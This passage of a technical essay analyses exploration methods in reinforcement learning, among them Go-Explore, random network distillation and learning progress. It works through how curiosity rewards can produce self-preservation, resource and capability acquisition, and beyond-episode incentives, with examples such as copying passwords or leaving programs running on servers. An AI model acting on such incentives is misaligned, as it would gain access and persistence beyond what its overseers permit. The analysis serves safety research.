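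The exploration stage of this version uses no neural network. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) describes that stage as "essentially a biased random tree search". The only network is trained at the end, and it is rewarded for scoring points.

### The scores on Montezuma's Revenge

In this game, an explorer collects keys and other items across a set of linked rooms. The best earlier algorithm tested with sticky actions averaged 11,618 points, and an average human scores 4,753. Ecoffet and colleagues reported these means for Go-Explore:

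| Version | What defines a cell | What the network does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration stage alone | Shrunken frames | No network | 24,758 |
| Full basic version | Shrunken frames | Learns from the best sequences after exploration ends | 43,791 |
| Full version with added knowledge | Position, room, level and keys held | Learns from the best sequences after exploration ends | 1,731,645 |
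| Policy-based version | Position, room, level and keys held | Returns to cells and does part of the exploring | 97,728 |

The first score came from replaying action sequences in a predictable game, and the other three came from networks playing with sticky actions. The highest score, which beat the human record of 1.2 million, relied on a hand-written program that read the explorer's position and keys from the screen. Even the basic version took 30 billion frames, about sixteen years of play at normal speed. Uber's earlier announcement, *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, reported an average above 400,000, but those tests varied the game only by random pauses at the start.

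A robotics experiment compared the same counting rule as a way to choose cells and as a reward. A simulated arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and earned task reward only on success. Go-Explore found successful sequences for every shelf within 20 million frames. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave an ordinary reinforcement learning agent an intrinsic reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the same cells. After 2 billion frames it had never succeeded and had not learned to grasp reliably, even though touching the object earned it a bonus. They attribute this mainly to derailment. The rule worked much better for choosing cells than as a reward for training a policy, so the designers had a practical reason to keep it out of the reward.

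### What passes from the search to the policy

Exploration can affect the final policy even when it isn't part of the reward. The policy learns from the highest-scoring sequences and can pick up any methods they contain. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the sequences include fetching keys, because keys open doors. If the same method ran on an office network and the best sequences included copying a password, the policy could learn to copy passwords without ever being rewarded for novelty. Task rewards already encourage this kind of instrumental acquisition.

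One version of Go-Explore also has an explicit preference for resources. When Ecoffet and colleagues gave it knowledge of the game, they added this term to each cell's weight:

$$W_{\text{location}} = \frac{2-h}{10} + k$$

Here $h$ is the number of horizontally neighbouring cells already in the archive. At each location, $k$ is 1 for the cell in which the explorer holds the most keys and 0 for the others. The stated reason is that an agent holding more keys can explore more. The key bonus stays the same however often a cell is visited, while the visit term shrinks towards zero. For example, two cells at the same location and level might each have both neighbours in the archive and 9,999 visits, but only one has a key. The cell without a key then has a total weight of 0.01 and the cell with a key has 1.01, so the search restarts from the cell with a key about a hundred times as often.

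The key bonus is a lasting preference for holding more, but it applies only in the rule for choosing where to restart. The final network never earns the bonus and learns to collect keys because doing so leads to points. Without the bonus, Go-Explore still reached the end of the game's third and last distinct level, though less efficiently, so the bonus speeds up the search but does not cause the key-collecting.

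### When a network does the exploring

Instead of reloading a saved state during the exploration stage, the policy-based version uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, a network that receives the current state and a target cell and tries to reach that cell. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) explain in the preprint of the same paper that the network follows the stored route to its destination one cell at a time. It gets a reward of 1 for each cell on the way and 3 for the last, plus the game's own reward, clipped to between −2 and 2. All these cells are already in the archive, so the bonuses reward returning to known places.

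Once the network has brought the agent to its target, exploration starts. Half the time the agent acts at random, and half the time the network stays in control and a fixed rule picks its new targets. The rule has a 10% chance of picking an adjacent cell that isn't in the archive and a 22.5% chance of picking any adjacent cell. Otherwise it picks a cell from the archive. If the agent goes more than 50 steps without finding a new cell, another rule starts to make its actions more random by dividing the network's scores for the possible actions by a growing factor, which reaches 2 after 150 steps.

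Exploration found over four times as many cells with the network in control as with random actions, and the lead grew as training went on. The network had become good at moving around, but rules outside it still decided where to go, when to try something unusual and what counted as new. One could test directly for a disposition to explore by giving the network a familiar target and checking whether it strays from the route when an unvisited room is close by. There is little reason to expect that it would, since training rewards it for reaching the cells it is given and for scoring points.

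Ecoffet and colleagues suggest several extensions, including learning which cells to return to and which to try to reach, and training a separate policy solely to explore. Each would move a decision from a fixed rule into a network.

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) keeps Go-Explore's archive but uses a large pretrained language model to decide which saved state to return to, which action to take there, and whether a new state is "interestingly new" enough to save. The prompt explains the Go-Explore strategy and includes the earlier exchanges. This procedure doesn't train the model, so the instruction to explore is in the prompt, and a user can delete it. The criterion for what is interesting comes from the model's earlier training, and the designers can't inspect it as they could a formula.

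The same network now decides what to explore and how to act, so the separation that made the basic version easy to analyse has largely gone. Training the model on records of its own searches would remove it completely. Robustification uses only the best sequences, so it teaches a network how to score. Full records would also include the choices of where to look next, so a network that learned to imitate them would learn to search.

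### Does selecting for novelty breed explorers?

Novelty search might still give a *lineage*, or line of descent, a disposition to spread. An agent whose mutated copies behave in varied ways is more likely to have a descendant that does something new. Biologists call this capacity *evolvability*. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (2013) that it can rise without any pressure to adapt. More evolvable organisms spread faster through the space of possible forms, so even random drift leaves them over-represented among the forms furthest from the starting point. They are also more likely to establish new niches, which their descendants then fill. Both effects appeared in simulations.

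Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, extend the argument to novelty search. They find that its constantly changing score favours individuals whose offspring move easily through the space of behaviours, even when that space is bounded, as in an enclosed maze. The capacity to adapt can also evolve under other pressures. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, saw self-replicating computer programs develop it through higher mutation rates and through genomes whose mutations led back to previously useful forms. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which bacteria had to keep switching between two ecological states, and one lineage evolved a highly mutable stretch of DNA that worked as a reversible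 switch.

The lineage argument is therefore well supported, but evolvability describes what happens to an agent's descendants under mutation. A highly evolvable robot can still spend its own episode driving straight into a corner. *Novelty search: a theoretical perspective* (Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx, 2019) argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling from the space of behaviours. If so, the robots it produces end up all over the maze, including close to the start, and no particular kind dominates.

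In 2014, Roby Velez and Jeff Clune took individual robots that novelty search had bred in one maze and put them in a new one, without further selection. The robots explored more of the new maze than randomly generated ones did, so some of what they had evolved carried over. But robots bred to reach a goal in the first maze explored the new one about equally well, probably because both groups had learned to get around without hitting walls. If novelty search had given its robots a lasting preference for new places, they should have explored more than the goal-bred robots, but they didn't, at least with networks this small.

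Evolvability would matter more in a system that keeps producing modified copies of itself after release, as some self-improving agents with archives do. A frozen network has no descendants, so any tendency of its lineage to spread has no effect.

### Creativity and control

The search can be hard to control even if none of its agents is curious. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can productively and predictably control the creativity of systems that keep innovating. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that such systems trade control for creativity, because guidance that suited an early stage may stop working later. It adds that they don't optimise a fixed, explicit objective. This is only partly true of novelty search, whose scoring rule is both fixed and explicit. But the behaviours that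 score well change with every addition to the archive, so a designer who knows the rule still can't say which behaviours it will select ten thousand agents later.

The designer keeps some control by choosing a behaviour description, which determines the differences that count, and can also set a fixed minimum standard to exclude behaviours that fail it. Lehman and Stanley proposed such standards mainly to make searches more efficient, but the standards could also rule out unsafe behaviour if someone can specify it in advance and check for it reliably.

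Checking the finished behaviour doesn't prevent harm done during the search. Hughes and colleagues call open-ended search "an ambitiously aggressive form of exploration" and hope that existing methods for exploring safely, such as penalties for large side effects, will carry over. Basic Go-Explore avoids the problem by exploring in a simulator, where reloading a saved state undoes the effects of the last hundred random actions. A search on live computer systems often can't reload a saved state, so its mistakes would last even if the network it finally trained had no tendency to explore.

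## Random network distillation: curiosity that continues after the game ends

Go-Explore kept its counting rule outside the reward, so no network learned from it. Random network distillation (RND) trains the policy directly on a novelty reward. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for video games, where the same screen rarely appears twice and a count of visits would nearly always be one. The method also lets the agent's expected curiosity reward continue past "game over", which raises the question of whether such a reward trains an agent to plan beyond a single episode.

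### A prediction problem with a fixed answer

RND relies on the fact that neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. It uses two networks besides the policy. The *target* network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The *predictor* network trains on the screens the agent has seen and learns to reproduce the target's numbers. The intrinsic reward for reaching a screen $x$ is the predictor's squared error:

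$$i = \|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ the predictor. Burda and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits by training a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measuring its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of training examples rose, so the error works as a rough visit count that also covers similar screens. The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so television static doesn't keep the error high as it does for an agent that must predict what happens next.

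In the main experiments, 128 copies of the game ran in parallel. After every 128 steps, the algorithm updated the policy, then trained the predictor on about a quarter of the new screens. The predictor never resets, so a room that has become familiar stays familiar in later episodes.

### Two forecasts of future reward

During training, the algorithm learns a *value estimate*, a forecast of the discounted reward still to come, and uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. Normally the forecast counts only reward up to the end of the episode. RND uses one forecast of this kind for the game's score and a second for curiosity reward. The second forecast also counts reward from later games, so it estimates a *non-episodic return*.

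Burda and colleagues explain why curiosity rewards should continue past game over with the example of Alice, a player attempting a tricky jump towards a suspected secret room. If her future reward dropped to zero at game over, she would be too cautious to jump, even though failing would only lose her the time it takes to replay familiar rooms. The forecast of future game score, however, should stop at game over. Otherwise, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this forever.

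A return is a sum of rewards, so the two forecasts can be added. Separate forecasts also allow separate discount factors, and the best setting was 0.999 for score and 0.99 for curiosity. The agent makes about fifteen decisions per second. At 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away (about seven seconds) counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 decisions away counts for almost nothing. At 0.999, a reward 1,000 decisions away still counts for 37%. The curiosity forecast therefore extends past the end of the game, but not far.

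### Montezuma's Revenge and the skulls

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 8,152 points at the end of training, well above the average human score. The same learning algorithm without the bonus averaged 2,497. The best agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. One longer run found all 24 and completed the level once.

Agents that received only the curiosity reward still found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. Those with the non-episodic return explored most. Their scores rose for a while because they picked up keys to reach new rooms, but the scores were not consistently high, since the agents had no reason to repeat an interaction once it had become familiar.

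The agents were also bad at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each door uses up a key. To open the last two doors, the agent must leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the curiosity reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points, so the agent rarely found this strategy. At least in this game, RND did not train a tendency to stockpile.

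Once an agent was collecting all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step in and out of laser gates, or hop on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this *dancing with skulls*. They suggest that dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remain rare in the predictor's training data, which keeps the curiosity reward for them high. In one recorded episode, this reward rose sharply when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and also when it lost a life. The non-episodic return probably also makes the agent more willing to take these risks, since a fatal mistake no longer cuts off all future curiosity reward.

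### Staying alive because the start is boring

The same group had run a broader experiment with no task reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.* The reward was the error in predicting the consequences of the agent's own actions. They also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it reveals too much about the task. In *Breakout*, for instance, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

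Without that signal, death is a transition like any other, and the agent should avoid it only if what follows is predictable. The agents did learn to avoid dying, which Burda and colleagues attribute to death returning them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as play goes on, and losing the last life restores the plain wall. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

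This is self-preservation without any reward for survival, and we can calculate its strength. Suppose an agent earns a curiosity reward of 1 at every step, and after dying it would spend 50 steps on familiar ground, earning nothing, before it earned 1 per step again. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from surviving is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, and the return from dying is $0.99^{50} \times 100$, or about 61. If the return ended at game over, dying would give 0, so the non-episodic return gives the agent a weaker reason to survive. If every restart instead opened on an unfamiliar level with a reward of 2 per step, the return from dying would be nearly 200, and the agent would do best to die at once.

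The obvious test of the explanation would be to change what comes after death, which the study did not do. The result also depends on games being designed with the interesting material further in. Curious agents outscored random ones in about three quarters of the Atari games but did worse than random play in a few.

The study offers some evidence that what the agents learned would carry over to new places. An agent trained by curiosity on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* learned the second level faster than one starting from scratch. But the curiosity reward stayed on during the second level, so the experiment shows that skills transferred but not whether an urge to explore did.

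### Looking past a reset, and changing what survives it

With a non-episodic return, reward from the next episode counts towards choices in the current one. This can give the agent a reason to acquire lasting things, but only if its actions can change the next episode.

Suppose an agent is in a nearly explored dungeon, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The reset restores everything, and the next episode is worth 20 points of curiosity reward, measured from its first step. The agent can restart now, or first spend one step looking into an unseen corner worth 1. If the return stops at the reset, looking is worth 1 and restarting is worth 0, so the agent looks. With a non-episodic return, restarting now is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ and looking first is worth $1 + 0.81 \times 20 = 17.2$, so the agent restarts. The next episode affects this choice, but the agent can only change how soon that episode begins.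 The episode will be worth 20 whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to invest in it.

Now suppose that a door propped open in one episode stays open in the next, and that this raises the next episode's value from 20 to 25. The current episode has one step left, and the agent can either look into the corner for 1 point or prop the door open for 0 points. If the return stops at the reset, it looks into the corner. With a non-episodic return, looking is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$ and propping the door is worth $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$, so it props the door. The agent gives up a reward now to start the next episode in better conditions, which is a *beyond-episode incentive* in the sense that matters for safety. A saved password or a program left running on a server could have the same effect as the propped door.

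The discount factor limits how long before the reset the agent will prop the door. If it had to do so 500 steps before, the extra 5 points would be worth about 0.03 at $\gamma = 0.99$, far less than the corner. At 0.999 they would be worth about 3, and the agent would prop the door.

RND on Atari is almost entirely a case of the first kind, because restarting a game restores every key and door. Only the predictor carries over from one game to the next. Visiting a room now lowers the agent's reward for visiting it later, which gives the agent no reason to gather anything. At most, it might save some unseen rooms for later, but discounting favours seeing them now.

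### Incentives that a short horizon only hides

Ending the return at the reset can fail to remove the second kind of incentive, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if a learner with unlimited capacity and training would learn that behaviour, and *hidden* if it would not. An agent *pursues* an incentive when it actually behaves that way. A short horizon hides the incentive, but the incentive is still present.

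Their test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but lowers its reward at the next step by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so each step is in effect its own episode. If the agent has just cooperated, defecting in the next two episodes earns 1/2 and then −1/2, a total of 0. Cooperating and then defecting earns 0 and then 1/2, a total of 1/2. Cooperating therefore lowers the reward in the current episode and raises it in the next, so an agent that cares only about the current episode should never cooperate.

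An ordinary policy-gradient learner almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, though nobody had changed the reward or the discount factor. Learners that happened to cooperate improved their own later conditions, so they scored well and the training copied their parameters. A simpler algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs even without selection among learners. It estimates the average reward for each move, and an agent that usually cooperates mostly gets the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0), so it can overrate cooperation.

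In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate and also shifted users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

So the second kind of incentive can shape an agent even if its curiosity return stops at every reset, as long as something the agent changes lasts past the reset and an outer process selects agents by their later results. Engineers do a crude version of this selection when they keep the best of several long training runs.

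### Never Give Up: novelty on two timescales

RND's bonus shrinks as the predictor learns, and an agent then has no reason to return to a familiar area that might lead somewhere new. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, wanted exploration that lasts throughout training. Their reward multiplies a fast measure of novelty by a slow one:

$$r^{i} = r^{\text{episodic}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

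The fast part, $r^{\text{episodic}}$, is close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts visits to similar states in the current episode. The agent stores these states in a memory that it empties at every reset. The slow part, $\alpha$, comes from the RND error over the agent's whole lifetime. The formula keeps the multiplier at 1 or above, so lifetime familiarity can remove a state's extra reward but not its episodic reward. A room with $\alpha = 3$ gives the agent three times the episodic reward. After thousands of episodes, the room still gives the full episodic reward on the first visit in each new episode.

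This works like the maze of forty squares with counts that reset, so training keeps reinforcing the full tour. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that the bonus will always partly drive the learned policy and that the behaviour "cannot be easily turned off". They therefore trained 32 policies inside one network, which takes $\beta$, the weight of the curiosity reward, as an input. At $\beta = 0$ it plays for score alone, and at 0.3 it explores most.

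The drive is now part of the policy, and a setting controls its strength, but the setting doesn't always separate exploring from playing for score. In many games, such as *Q\*bert*, every setting led to much the same play. In *Beam Rider* different settings led to very different play, yet the score-only policy averaged 68,700 points, against 188,200 for a similar agent that had never trained on curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues think that what the network learned for exploring interfered slightly with playing for score.

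They also give good evidence that curiosity can train a general habit of exploring. In a test with no task reward, the agent started each episode in a new random maze whose walls changed colour at every step. It learned to follow each branch as far as it could, then backtrack, sometimes for dozens of steps, to reach an unexplored one. It did this in mazes it had never seen. The robots bred by novelty search had shown little sign of doing so. However, the network receives its latest curiosity reward as an input, so the exploring may depend partly on that signal. Fixing the input at zero would show how much.

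*Agent57* (2020) built on this design by adding a controller that, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), chooses among policies ranging from very exploratory to purely score-seeking as training proceeds. This moves part of the decision about how much to explore from the policy back to the training procedure.

### Bonuses that pay themselves back

All these bonuses can change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about visit counts, prediction-error curiosity and RND, and *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes the same point about two newer bonuses that reset every episode. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because its bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ adds up to the same total on every route, as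 in the maze.

In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) cite the example of an agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in small circles, because it earned reward each time it approached the goal and lost none when it moved away. If the reward were instead the change in a potential that measures closeness to the goal, with no discounting, each full circle would earn zero.

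Their paper extends the method to curiosity. The agent receives its bonuses $F_0, F_1, \ldots$ as usual until the last of the episode's $N$ steps, when it has to give them back:

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

Suppose an episode has three steps, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the first two bonuses are 1 and 0.5. The final penalty is $1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9$, or about 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, it is $0.81 \times 1.79 = 1.45$, which equals the discounted sum of the two bonuses. Prolonging the episode wouldn't help the agent, because the penalty grows by a factor of $1/0.9$ at each step, which cancels the discount. An optimal agent under this scheme therefore has no curiosity-based reason to stay alive.

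The method works on a learning agent only because the agent is slow to discover the deduction at the end of each episode. Forbes and colleagues delay the deduction so that the agent pursues the bonuses early in training and stops later. They warn that the agent may at first learn that the end of an episode is bad because the deduction comes then, and they subtract the average bonus to reduce this effect. In a small grid world with a locked door and a key, the method kept agents from settling on a poor policy.

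The proof requires that the bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet that condition, but empowerment, a measure of control over future states, does not. In a different extension, *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) lets the potential depend on what the agent knows as well as on where it is. The paper proves that such bonuses can't make an agent that learns how to learn pursue the bonus at the expense of the real reward.

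*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the payback method and two relatives on a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none of them beat plain RND. The paper's replacement method compares the forecasts for score and curiosity, and adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best for the score. It did better than plain RND and, unlike the payback method, doesn't need episodes. In practice it relies on learned forecasts, and errors in them can weaken its protection against the bonus changing the best action.

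These guarantees apply to the policy that is best for the reward, not to the habits a network may keep from when it was still learning from bonuses. On Turner's account of reinforcement, early rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the exploring, and a deduction hundreds of steps later may do little to weaken them. Shaping also doesn't discourage acquisition that the task itself rewards.

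### Agents that never reset

Some researchers want agents with no episodes. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, describe an agent that learns throughout a single uninterrupted life. They point out that a reset can replenish resources, undo changes to the environment and rescue an agent from a bad situation. Without resets, doors the agent opens stay open unless something closes them, and resources it uses up stay used up. The door-propping example then becomes the normal case, and only the discount factor and the agent's foresight limit how far in advance it can prepare for later benefits.

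Removing resets also makes exploration harder. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) studied simulated and real robots that never returned to a starting position. They often explored poorly and learned much more slowly or failed. Making their actions more random whenever progress stalled recovered the lost performance. Engineers who drop resets therefore have a practical reason to strengthen exploration, even though its effects persist without resets.

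Meinert and colleagues list ten properties such an agent should have, including choosing what information to gather and learning reusable skills before any task rewards them. As of October 2026, they knew of no published evaluation that showed all ten in one agent.

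## Learning progress: curiosity that can run out

Random network distillation can handle television static because its predictor has a fixed target to learn. Schmidhuber's first curious system, from 1990, had no such protection. One neural network predicted what the agent would sense next, another chose the actions, and the curiosity reward was proportional to the first network's error. The design relied on predictions improving wherever they were bad. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) explains that this fails where the world is random or too complicated for the predictor, because the error stays high and the agent keeps going back. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after the example of television static.

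In 1991 Schmidhuber started rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, a quantity now known as *learning progress*. One version added a network that learned to forecast how much each observation would change the predictor. Static pushes the predictor in a different direction every time, so the predictor hardly changes in the long run, and the added network learned to forecast no progress from static. A 1995 version measured progress as information gain, the change in the predictor's beliefs.

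Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes the same idea in terms of storage. Newton's law of gravity lets an observer record many falling apples in fewer bits, and the reward is the number of bits saved. An agent earns no reward in a dark room, where it can already compress everything it sees, or from watching white noise, which it can never compress.

### Three buttons

A small example shows how far the two rewards differ. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, give the standard formulas. If the agent gave an observation probability $p$ beforehand and would give it probability $p'$ after learning from it, then

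$$\text{prediction error} = -\log_2 p \qquad\qquad \text{learning progress} = \log_2 p' - \log_2 p$$

with both measured in bits.

Suppose a room has three buttons. The first tosses a fair coin and the second always rings a bell, and the agent already knows both facts. The third always turns on a green light, but the agent starts with no idea whether the light will be green or red. After $g$ green lights and no red ones, it puts the chance of green at $(g+1)/(g+2)$, which starts at 1/2 and climbs towards 1. The first press of the third button therefore has an error of 1 bit. The agent then puts the chance of green at 2/3, so its progress is $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. The table compares the first and hundredth presses of each button, and includes the counting bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$.

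| Button | Prediction error | Learning progress | Counting bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (pure noise) | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0.1 |
| Bell (already mastered) | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0.1 |
| Light (learnable) | 1, then 0.014 | 0.415, then 0.0001 | 1, then 0.1 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error ends up pressing the coin button indefinitely. An agent rewarded for learning progress presses the light button until it has learned the rule, and then has no reason to press any button. The counting bonus treats all three buttons alike.

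The totals differ even more. Over 10,000 presses, the coin yields 10,000 bits of error. The light yields about 13 bits of error but only 1 bit of learning progress, because progress on it sums to $\log_2\frac{2(N+1)}{N+2}$ after $N$ presses, which never exceeds 1. That ceiling equals the agent's surprise at the first press, the most that learning could remove.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove a general version of this split. The expected prediction error equals the information gained about how the world works plus the world's own randomness, which doesn't shrink as the agent learns. For the coin, that randomness is 1 bit at every press.

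### Robots that look for progress

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) considers physical robots, for which a wall could have the same effect as a noisy TV. A robot that seeks prediction errors might run into the wall again and again because it can't predict how it will bounce.

Rewarding progress can fail if progress is measured across different activities. Suppose the robot is rewarded when its recent average prediction error is lower than its earlier average. If it stops trying to grip an object, which it predicts badly, and starts doing something it predicts well, its average error drops although it has learned nothing. The robot then earns more by switching between activities than by practising any of them.

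Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, avoids this by comparing prediction errors only among similar situations. The robot stores its experiences and sorts them into regions, splitting a region in two when it holds too many. Each region has its own predictor and its own record of errors. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates and finds which region each one falls into. It usually picks the one whose region has shown the fastest recent drop in error, and otherwise acts at random.

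They first tested the algorithm on a simulated two-wheeled robot that shared a room with a toy. The robot controlled its wheels and the pitch of a sound, and tried to predict its distance from the toy. The toy reacted differently to three ranges of pitch, which the robot was not told about. Sounds in the first range made the toy move at random. Sounds in the second made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero. Sounds in the third made it stand still, so the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, and this relationship took longer to learn.

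For about 250 steps, the robot tried everything. It then concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump. After about 3,000 steps, it switched to those that made the toy stand still and spent 85% of its time on them. It rarely made the sounds that set the toy moving at random. Across 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, and slightly more accurately. A robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error spent its time on uninteresting sounds.

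In the playground experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put a Sony AIBO robot dog, which couldn't walk, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, bash or look at. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

Neither robot is evidence of a learned drive to acquire. The preference for progress is a rule written into the program, which the robot applies afresh at each step. Oudeyer and colleagues also limited the rule to one step ahead to make their results easier to interpret. A robot that considers only the next step has no reason to fetch a key now in order to learn something later.

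### What runs out, and what doesn't

Oudeyer and colleagues compare their robot's motivation with drives for food and warmth. The comparison fits only partly, because an animal stops eating when it is full, whereas the algorithm tries to keep learning progress as high as possible. Once the robot masters an activity, that activity stops being rewarding and the robot looks for another. In a world with a fixed set of things to learn, the reward eventually runs out, but a robot that keeps meeting new things to learn can keep getting it.

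Visit counts have a similar limit, but it depends heavily on the world having a fixed set of states. Suppose the bonus for the $n$th visit to a state is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, where $\beta$ sets its size and the counts last for the agent's lifetime. The total from $N$ visits to one state is close to $\beta(2\sqrt{N} - 1.46)$. An agent that spreads 10,000 steps evenly over 100 states visits each 100 times and earns about 18.59β from each, or 1,859β in all. With 400 states, it visits each 25 times and earns about 8.64β from each, or 3,456β. By the end, the reward per step has faded to 0.1β in the smaller world and 0.2β in the larger, but the agent has earned nearly twice as much in the world with four times as many states.

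Access to new states is worth more when the agent gets it late. Another 10,000 steps in the same 100 states would earn only about 827β, while spreading those steps over 300 new states behind a locked door would earn about 3,050β. The key to that door is therefore worth more than 2,200β to an agent that had almost exhausted its reward. An agent with a fading bonus still has a reason to seek access, because the relative gain from reaching new states grows as its current ones become familiar.

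A learning-progress reward gives the agent a reason to open the door only if it can learn something from the states behind it. If the 300 new states are 300 coin tosses, an agent that already knows what a coin does gets no learning-progress reward for them, though it would still get the full counting bonus. If they contain 300 different rules, the reward depends on how much the agent can learn from them.

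How far ahead the agent looks also matters. Schmidhuber's formal theory describes an agent with a single life, no resets and no discounting, which tries to maximise all its future reward. He notes that this objective takes account of the possibility of extending the agent's life. An agent that pursued it perfectly would try to survive for as long as it expected to learn more, and would prepare for discoveries far in the future. In Schmidhuber's example, every red box holds a new, easily learnable pattern and every blue box holds noise, so the agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. This policy stays useful for as long as closed red boxes remain, even though the reward from each box runs out.

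He recommends building curiosity into agents, but admits that his argument assumes a better understanding of the past can only help, and that it ignores the possibility that curiosity is harmful.

### Restarting a reward that has run out

Whether something is learnable depends partly on the learner. A program that only gathers statistics on recent digits of π will never predict the next one better than chance, so the digits are a noisy TV on which it makes no learning progress. But a very short program generates every digit, so a learner able to search for such programs could compress the whole sequence and would earn a large reward. The robot's bounce off the wall is similar, since it follows ordinary mechanics and a robot with good enough sensors could learn to predict it.

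An agent that has learned everything it can may therefore still have a way to earn more, by improving its sensors, memory or computing. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, makes this the centre of a research agenda. He argues that curiosity creates pressure for "capability expansion". If poor sensing is what limits the agent's learning, it should improve its sensing, and the same goes for its memory, its computing and its ability to act. His agent maximises learning progress minus the cost of resources:

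$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\big(r_t - \lambda_O C_O - \lambda_E C_E - \lambda_C C_C - \lambda_M C_M\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the learning progress at step $t$, and the four costs are for observing, acting, computing and keeping memories. Each $\lambda$ weights its cost. The agent can also act to change its own capacities, such as the bandwidth of its sensors.

Csaky predicts that such an agent will invest in better connections with its environment "until costs dominate". The buttons show how this could work. Suppose the agent has learned everything in its room and can give up some reward to get a sensor that reveals 20 more lights, each with a rule like the green one's. Each press with the sensor subtracts 0.05 bits of reward. Successive presses of one light yield 0.415, 0.170, 0.093, 0.059 and 0.041 bits of progress, so the fifth press would reduce total reward. The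 first four yield 0.737 bits of progress, less 0.2 for using the sensor, which leaves a net gain of 0.537 bits per light and about 10.7 bits for all 20. Without discounting, the agent should give up as much as 10.7 bits for the sensor, use it for 80 presses, and then turn it off.

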